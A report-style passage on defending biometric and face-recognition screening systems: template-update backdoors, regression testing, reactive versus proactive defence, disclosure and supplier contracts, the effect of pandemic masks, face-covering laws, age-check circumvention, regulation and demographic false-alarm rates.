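Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, showed that an attacker could use template updates to shift a victim's template gradually until the system accepted both the victim and the attacker. An attacker with full knowledge of the system succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten injected samples. An attacker without that knowledge would presumably do worse. The paper also presents a defence based on the direction of the changes, since malicious updates keep moving a template the same way.

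An owner can add a simpler safeguard by keeping the original enrolment photo and requiring every update to match it at a strict threshold. This limits the total drift, but people whose looks have changed a lot must enrol again. Passport gates avoid the problem because the photo on the chip never changes. Watchlists may still have it, because if staff add a camera picture to a wanted man's entry after a mistaken alert, the innocent person in the picture will keep setting off alerts.

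### A regression suite

A regression suite is a set of tests that every new version must pass before release, to show that it can still do what the old one did.

| Part | Contents | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks | Every attack type that has ever worked, with several artefacts of each | No type detected clearly worse than before |
| New attack | Copies from a maker whose work the developer hasn't seen | Missed-attack rate below a limit set before retraining |
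| Honest people | Consenting volunteers at the owner's cameras, in good and bad light | False-alarm rate within its limit for each group |
| Face matching | Lookalikes, relatives, morphs and old photos | No rise in false matches or false non-matches |
| Failures | Blurred pictures, crashes and lost connections | The person goes to a full manual check |

The owner adds each newly discovered attack to the first part once the fix for it is deployed, and never removes an attack because it seems out of date. Attackers can return to an old method, such as printed photos, as soon as a new version of the system stops detecting it.

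An average can hide a regression. In *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation*, the extra training data that cut the average error to 2.35% raised the error on one of the four test datasets from 2.50% to 3.33%. An unchanged miss rate for one attack type can also hide a regression. If a new version misses 30 masks that the old one caught and catches 30 that the old one missed, the total stays the same but attackers have 30 new masks to use. Comparing the versions picture by picture reveals these changes and helps separate real ones from luck. If the pictures are independent, luck alone would produce a split as uneven as 40 new misses and 15 new catches only about once in a thousand times.

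Testing more attack types raises the chance of rejecting a harmless update. If a suite covers 20 types and the owner rejects any version with a result on even one type bad enough to occur by chance only one time in 20, a harmless update has a 64% chance of rejection. Repeating the test on the type that failed, with fresh artefacts, is better than loosening the rule for all types.

### Waiting for attacks or anticipating them

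*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017) distinguishes reactive from proactive defence. A reactive defender studies each attack after it happens and retrains the software or gives it new features to look for. Before release, a proactive defender models the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities, simulates the likely attacks and fixes the weaknesses they expose.

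The main argument for proactive defence is that if the defender waits for the first attack, somebody has to suffer it. Biggio and colleagues add that proactive defence makes attackers spend more time, skill and money on finding the next weakness, so each round of the contest lasts longer. But *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) acknowledges that a simulation can't account for unknown or changing aspects of the attacker. An owner may therefore spend a year preparing for an attack that nobody tries, such as one using patterned glasses.

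Reactive defence responds to attacks after they appear. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) gives spam filtering as an example. In 2005 spammers began hiding their text inside images, so developers built filters that could read it. Spammers then obscured the text with visual noise, and developers trained filters on the appearance of the images instead. Biggio and Roli say that reacting can sometimes be more effective than relying on prediction alone. They recommend detecting new attacks early, retraining often and having experts verify the software's decisions. They also suggest honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable services that collect samples of new attacks.

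Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* that a reactive defender can compete with the best fixed proactive defence, even against an attacker who knows the defender's strategy. The defender doesn't need to know what the attacker wants, but has to learn from all past attacks instead of overreacting to the latest. Retraining a face screening system only on the latest mask would be such an overreaction.

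Organizations can learn from past attacks only if they find out about them. A bank usually discovers a fraudulent account when the money disappears, so it can react within weeks and survive the loss. That lets it put much of its budget into fast detection and retraining. A border agency may never learn that an impostor got through, and a single one could do enormous harm, so it needs to spend more on testers who invent attacks. The bank should still use some testers, because its first victim loses money before it can react, and the agency's testers should study every real case they can get.

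### What to disclose, and to whom

A repair can reveal the weakness it addresses. The EU published its regulation on liquids on 31 July 2024 but gave airports until 1 September to prepare. The text contained no technical details, but anyone could infer from the limit on container size that the scanners had trouble with larger containers. Press reports soon confirmed this. Gulf Today's *European airports reimpose 100ml limit on liquid items in hand baggage* (2024) described a technical report that questioned the software's reliability. For a month, people could read about the problem while airports with these scanners could still accept the larger containers. Britain had given another clue in June by reimposing the limit at six airports, according to Voyages d'Affaires' *The European Union again limits the use of liquid containers at airports*.

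Where possible, the owner should put a containment measure into effect the day it is announced. A broad rule, such as asking everyone to remove hats, scarves and glasses, reveals less than a sign about one kind of glasses, but it slows down more people. Software repairs can go out with routine updates, though attackers who test the system before and after may still notice the difference.

Complete secrecy also causes harm. An airport that keeps a flaw to itself leaves other airports with the same technology exposed. About 700 C3 scanners were in use or being installed in 21 EU countries in July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Around 700 scanners in use or being installed at EU airports* (2025). Buyers who can't see test results may choose the weaker product, and its supplier has less reason to improve it. Inspectors can't tell whether anyone has fixed a flaw.

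Biggio and colleagues advise designers to make minimal assumptions about what they can keep secret, but Biggio and Roli list hiding information as a defence against attackers who probe a system. The two positions are compatible if the owner keeps secret what is easy to change, such as exact thresholds and the artefacts in the test suite, and assumes that attackers will learn the rest.

What the owner discloses, and when, should depend on the recipient. The supplier and the regulator need the full details at once, including the artefact. Other owners of the product need to know which versions are affected and how to contain the attack, but not how to reproduce it. The owner can wait until after the repair to tell the public, and should then say when it discovered the problem, how long the repair took and roughly how serious the problem was. That statement should have a deadline, perhaps six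 months, so that a slow repair doesn't delay it indefinitely.

### What to put in the contract

Most owners can't repair the software themselves, so their options after an attack depend on what the supplier has promised. Any legal duties to monitor the system apply in addition to these terms. The deadlines below are suggestions for a border gate, and an online service would need shorter ones.

| Subject | What the supplier agrees to |
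|---|---|
| Configuration | Name the exact hardware, software version, thresholds and operating procedure, and change none of them without the owner's consent |
| Warning | Tell the owner within 24 hours of confirming a working attack on any customer's system |
| Update times | Propose containment within three days and deliver a repaired version within 60 |
| Retest rights | Provide a copy of any version for testers of the owner's choice, and let the owner share the results with regulators and other customers |
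| Rollback | Keep the previous version ready to restore within an hour, and rehearse the change twice a year |
| Data | Train on pictures from service only with written permission |
| Missed deadlines | Pay for the extra staff that containment requires, and accept cancellation if the delay continues |

The public list of cabin-bag scanners in ECAC (2026) is a model for the first term. Each entry names the hardware, the version of the detection algorithm, the trays and the operating procedure. One scanner has two entries with the same algorithm version because the trays and the edition of the procedure differ. For a face gate, the equivalent entry would include the camera, the lighting and the instructions to officers.

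Such precision slows repairs if every small change needs a full laboratory test. The contract can allow minor updates after the regression suite alone and reserve the full retest for a new model, camera or sensor. It should also let the owner tighten a threshold in an emergency without asking anyone. The owner should book testing time in advance, because retest rights are of little use if no laboratory is free. When the EU took three months longer than Britain to recertify the same scanners, ACI EUROPE blamed inefficient coordination of testing and assessment. The association represents airports that were losing money, but the delay is documented.

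Rollback needs the most care. Restoring the old version also restores the weakness that the update repaired, so the owner has to reinstate the containment measure too. In face matching, the two versions of the software may also produce templates that can't be compared with each other. If an update converts a watchlist of 10,000 people to the new format and deletes the old templates, the previous version will have nothing to search. The owner should keep both sets until the new version has proved reliable, and keep the original photos so that either version can rebuild its templates.

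## When the public, the law and ordinary habits change

A screening system can get worse without any new attack, because the honest people it screens change their behavior. They may cover their faces during a pandemic, refuse to be photographed, or look for a way round a check they dislike. The error rates the owner measured at installation then no longer apply. The law also changes, and limits how the owner can respond.

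### Pandemic masks

In early 2020, millions of people began wearing masks over half their faces for reasons unrelated to cameras. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, measured the effect of masks on 89 face-matching algorithms that developers had submitted to NIST before the pandemic. They digitally added masks to photos of travellers entering the United States and compared them with the same people's unmasked photos from immigration applications. They set the thresholds to allow one false match in 100,000.

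That November, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) added 65 newer algorithms. Developers had evidently adapted some of them to masks. The table shows how often the software failed to match people to their own photos.

| | Submitted before the pandemic | Submitted from mid-March 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Best algorithms, no mask | 0.3% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
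| Best algorithms, masked | about 5% | 2.4% to 5% |
| Some others with errors under 1% on unmasked faces, masked | 20% to 50% | 10% to 40% |
| Median increase, mask below the nose | 10 times | 6 times |
| Median increase, typical mask | 25 times | 20 times |
| Median increase, mask up to the eyes | 36 times | 30 times |

The median error on masked faces fell by about a quarter between the two groups, and a few developers cut theirs by as much as nine-tenths. But the best software in late 2020 was only as accurate on masked faces as the best software of mid-2017 was on unmasked ones.

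At the example checkpoint, which handles 50,000 travellers a day, software that fails on 0.3% of bare faces would wrongly reject 150 people a day. If 30% of travellers started wearing masks and the software failed on 5% of them, it would wrongly reject 855. Another product might fail on 1% of bare faces and 50% of masked ones, so its wrongful rejections would rise from 500 to 7,850. A buyer who tested both products only on bare faces would have found a difference of just 350 people a day.

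An honest traveller can usually fix a rejection by trying again in a better pose. Ngan and colleagues warn that this may not work with a mask, because the software may fail on the same covered face every time. Asking people to pull the mask below the nose helps more, as the table suggests, but the mask then doesn't protect as intended for a few seconds.

Masks slightly reduced false matches when only the person in the live picture wore one. When both pictures showed masked faces, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches. This could happen at an airport that photographs masked passengers at check-in and compares them with masked faces at boarding, or with a watchlist that includes masked faces. In the earlier example, a list of 10,000 faces gave false alerts for about 1% of innocent passers-by. If every face on that list were masked, the same increase would raise the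 rate to between about 10% and 63% for masked passers-by.

The tests used plain masks, digitally added and fitted to each face, so real masks may have caused different errors. Ngan and colleagues also postponed breaking down the results by demographic group. Current products probably handle masks much better, but developers may be as unprepared for the next change in habits as they were for this one.

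### How much a covered face reveals

Widespread mask-wearing also made a covered face a weaker sign of an attacker to an officer. Suppose half of all attackers cover their faces. If 0.1% of the honest public does so, an attacker is 500 times as likely as an honest person to have a covered face (50% ÷ 0.1%), but if 30% does, an attacker is only 1.7 times as likely.

| Honest people with covered faces | Ratio | Covered honest people a day | Attackers among people with covered faces |
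|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5% | 10 | 2,500 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 30% | 1.7 | 15,000 | 1 in 300,000 |

The last two columns use the example checkpoint, where one attacker arrives every ten days. A rule that sends every covered face to an officer would take little officer time in the first row but be unworkable in the last, although neither the software nor the attackers have changed. If 80% of the public wore masks, a covered face would be slight evidence that the person is not an attacker.

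Attackers would probably wear masks more often too, because a mask attracts less attention when many people wear one. Even if every attacker wore one, the ratio in the last row would rise only to 3.3. The owner can track this by regularly counting face coverings among ordinary visitors, and should decide in advance at what level to suspend the rule and when to bring it back. Winter scarves and summer sunglasses cause the same problem on a smaller scale every year.

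### Covering up for privacy or protest

Some people avoid recognition because they don't want anyone to record where they were. *When State Watches Protest* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) describes a police camera mast rising behind students protesting in Delhi about a leaked exam paper. In California, protester Julissa Ruiz Ramirez said she didn't want to show her face because people had threatened her and published her personal details, according to *ACLU Settles Lawsuit with Modesto Over Mask Ban* (ACLU of Northern California, 2026). *Protest rights*, by the British civil-liberties group Liberty, gives other examples of people who cover their faces, including people at risk from infection, women who wear the niqab and people who wear keffiyehs at Palestine solidarity protests. All of them are evading recognition in the technical sense, and a camera can't distinguish them from a wanted man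 hiding his face.

Police in England and Wales can now designate areas where covering one's face at a protest is a crime. The offence came into force on 29 June 2026 (Byline Times, 2026). An inspector can designate an area if a protest there is likely to involve crime, and the maximum penalty is a month in prison, a £1,000 fine or both, according to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet. Whetton (2025) writes in *Legislating against concealing identity at protests*, an analysis of the bill, that a designation lasts up to 24 hours and that police can extend it for another 24. Police could already order people to uncover their faces, but the government says some walked on and covered them again.

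Supporters and critics disagree about whom the offence will harm. The government says it exempts coverings worn for health, religion or work, but Liberty says it would criminalise people in niqabs and keffiyehs. On paper, the exemption protects people in niqabs, though an officer still has to apply it correctly in a crowd. It protects people in keffiyehs less well, because political solidarity isn't an exempt reason. In the House of Lords, Lord Strasburger objected that people could commit the offence without knowing it. The minister replied that police must give written notice of the place, the period and the offence (Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026)).

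Police used the power on 12 September at rival demonstrations over migration in Portsmouth, where violence had broken out the previous weekend. Protesters came with their faces uncovered, and a man in a plastic mask took it off when officers explained the rule, according to Hits Radio's *Portsmouth protests appear to pass peacefully*. The local police and crime commissioner said officers had applied the rule equally to both sides. The day was mostly peaceful, but police also sent hundreds of officers and kept the groups apart, so the ban's effect is unknown. The Metropolitan Police authorised the power in part of London in October, according to Cedar News' *London Police Authorise Face-Covering Removal Powers for Sunday’s Events* (2026).

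Some officers see powers to remove face coverings as a condition for using face recognition. The Scottish Police Federation said in Scottish Legal News' *Police call for powers to remove face coverings* that there was "little point" in spending millions on cameras if people could hide from them. It wants exemptions similar to England's. Amnesty International UK objects to the cameras themselves over privacy, accuracy and bias.

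Modesto, California, had a harsher rule, which made wearing a face covering at a protest a crime punishable by up to six months in jail. Police arrested five people at a rally in June 2025. A federal court blocked the rule a year later, and in November 2026 the city agreed to drop the ban on face coverings. The dispute cost the city nearly $825,000, according to CBS News' *Modesto moves to repeal controversial protest mask ban after $825,000 legal battle*. Americans are also arguing about whether law enforcement officers should wear masks. The New York City Bar Association's *On the Continued Use of Masks by Law Enforcement* calls for officers to stop wearing them because masks make officers harder to hold to account.

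A ban on face coverings makes a covered face informative again, but it may mainly indicate that the wearer is exempt. Suppose a ban reduces the number of covered faces in a crowd from 3,000 to 50, and 40 of those 50 people have a medical or religious reason that the law accepts. Officers who stop everyone with a covering will then mostly stop exempt people. People who can't safely uncover may also stay at home, which camera data won't show.

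### Opting out at the airport

Passengers can openly refuse a face scan at airport security in the United States. TSA photographs passengers to compare them with their ID, and an officer checks the ID of those who decline. Passengers gained a new reason to decline in September, when the inspector general published a summary of the audit described earlier. The audit found a "significant weakness" in how the technology protects passengers' data, according to *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding* (Cope and Ladun, 2026), an article from the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation. The details are classified, so passengers can't judge how serious the weakness is. TSA says it is committed to protecting their privacy.

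Opting out changes who the software screens. Suppose 2% of honest travellers and half of all attackers opt out. If the automated check misses 5% of the attackers it screens and an officer alone misses 30%, the checkpoint misses 17.5% of attackers overall, while tests of the automated lane still show a 5% miss rate. Covert testers should therefore opt out on some of their visits.

Treating a refusal as suspicious would be a poor remedy. On those figures, the example checkpoint would see about 20,000 honest refusals for each attacker who refuses, and people are no longer free to refuse if refusing leads to questioning. Improving the officer's check would protect the checkpoint without penalising anyone.

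Refusals can also make the software look fairer than it is. Suppose it gives false alarms for 1% of a group of 45,000 travellers and 5% of a second group of 5,000. The overall rate is 1.4%. If half of the smaller group gets tired of the alarms and opts out, the overall rate falls to 1.2%, even though each group's rate is unchanged.

### Age checks and a determined public

Online age checks show how large numbers of people with no special skills respond to screening. Since July 2025, UK law has required effective age checks on services that children are likely to use before those services show pornography and some other harmful material. The regulator, Ofcom, counted more than 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the six months after the requirement began, 23 times as many as in the six months before (*Report on the use of age assurance*, 2026). The most widely offered method was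 facial age estimation, in which software guesses a person's age from a picture.

Estimates of how many children evade age checks vary greatly with the question asked. In an Ofcom survey, 5% of children said they had bypassed an age check and 16% thought they could, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms*. In a government-commissioned survey of 2,299 people aged 11 to 17 in May 2026, 39% said they had bypassed at least one (BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026)). BMG's question counted tick boxes and requests for a date of birth, which a child can pass by lying. Its survey also left out younger children, who bypass checks less often. Both surveys rely on what children admit to.

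Hardly any of the children surveyed used the methods that worry security engineers. Among those who had pretended to be older, 45% gave a false date of birth, 11% used a relative's ID and 6% (about 1.5% of all the children surveyed) used altered pictures or disguises. More than half of all the children had chosen a website, app or game because it had no check or an easy one. Ofcom found that almost half of the pornography sites that children visited had no age check. Simple methods can also spread by word of mouth, as half of the children who had got round a check learned how from friends.

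Adults changed their habits too, which makes evasion harder to measure. The Independent reported that Pornhub lost 31% of its visitors in a month. Daily use of apps for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a British user appear to be abroad, doubled to about 1.5 million people before falling to 900,000 by November. Nobody knows how many of the new users were children. BMG Research found that 22% of children had used a VPN in the previous three months, most commonly for privacy. A service that treated every VPN user as a child evading a check would misjudge both adults and children who use VPNs for privacy.

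Most services in Ofcom's sample had responded to circumvention, for example by adding liveness detection, a form of PAD that checks that a live person is present. Others had no liveness detection, or had set no "challenge age", a rule that a face must look some years older than 18 to pass without further proof. Some large social media services rely instead on age inference, which guesses age from a user's behaviour. Ofcom has "serious doubts" about some of these models and has opened a formal investigation into one platform's checks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance*. Providers also have a grievance, because sites that introduced checks often lost visitors and advertising income while some sites without checks gained visitors.

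In December 2025, Australia banned under-16s from having accounts on major social media. Three months later, more than eight in ten teenagers were still using social media, while the share with accounts had fallen from 52% to 42%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026), which covered a study by Australia's online safety regulator. The government defended the ban by comparing it to drinking-age laws (iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online*). The comparison is fair, since a rule that many people break may still do some good, and the share with accounts did fall by about a fifth.

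The main weakness of Australia's social media ban was that few children faced a serious check. Another study attributed the ban's limited effect to platforms that let users declare their own age (Moon (2026), in *Australia's social media ban may not be that effective, study finds*). In a survey by the research company Pureprofile, only 31% of children had ever had a face scan, and nearly half of those said they had passed as over 16 (AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026)). If the scanned children were typical, scanning every child would still let nearly half through.

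Britain plans a similar restriction for spring 2027. A challenge age will be harder to use there, because requiring a face to look 20 would send most 16-year-olds to a second check, and many of them have no driving licence or bank card to show.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) comes closest to legally requiring providers to plan for adversaries who adapt. Providers of high-risk systems must make them resilient to outsiders who try to exploit their weaknesses, including with inputs designed to cause mistakes. After selling a system, they must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Watchlist cameras count as high-risk, but software that only verifies a claimed identity doesn't, so these duties largely don't apply to an ordinary passport gate. It is less clear whether they apply to a gate that identifies travellers without a passport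 by searching many photos.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as biometrics, so a contract should bind the supplier to them whichever date applies. The duties generally cover systems already in use only after a significant change in design, although public authorities must comply by a final deadline. An owner planning a major repair should therefore ask whether it would count as such a change. The Act has banned most live face recognition by police in public places since February 2025, with exceptions for serious crimes and threats.

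In Britain, the rules depend on how the technology is used. Immigration officers have the watchlist rules mentioned earlier. Ofcom's guidance says age checks must be accurate, robust, reliable and fair. For police cameras, an important precedent is the 2020 Bridges case, in which the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police. The force had left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex.

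The United States relies heavily on state laws and on agencies' powers over particular users. Illinois requires private companies to get written consent before they collect a face template, while federal border rules require non-citizens to be photographed. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years, after alleging that its watchlist cameras had wrongly flagged customers, particularly women and people of colour.

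### Who gets the false alarms

False alarms are rarely spread evenly across demographic groups. NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects found that many algorithms had false match rates 10 to 100 times higher for some groups than for others. The rates were often highest for people from East Asia, East Africa and West Africa. Britain's National Physical Laboratory later tested the software that police use to search custody photos. At one setting, the software gave a false match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

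The Guardian reported in December 2025 that police chiefs had raised the threshold in response, but reversed the decision after forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The forces had reason to want those leads, but Black and Asian people bore most of the risk from false leads.

A revision that looks acceptable on average may not be acceptable to the people it affects most. Suppose a stricter PAD threshold raises the average false-alarm rate from 1% to 3%, with a rate of 2.5% for nine-tenths of travellers and 7.5% for the rest. Someone who crosses twice a week would expect about eight false alarms a year in the smaller group, compared with fewer than three in the larger one. The alarms will also tend to recur for the same people, because a face that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger more.

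The owner should therefore set a limit on the false-alarm rate for each group before developing a repair, and choose a different repair if any group's rate exceeds its limit. The limit should depend on what an alarm leads to, which may be two minutes with an officer at a passport gate but a police stop at a street camera. Giving each group its own threshold would even out the rates, but the system would then have to classify people by race, and attackers could look for the most lenient category.

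Checking the limits requires enough volunteers from every group. In a test with 40 people from the smaller group, a true rate of 7.5% would produce three alarms on average, but one or none about one time in five. An owner could easily mistake that result for a rate of 2.5%. With 400 volunteers, a rate of 7.5% would produce about 30 alarms and a rate of 2.5% about 10, so the owner would be very unlikely to confuse the two.
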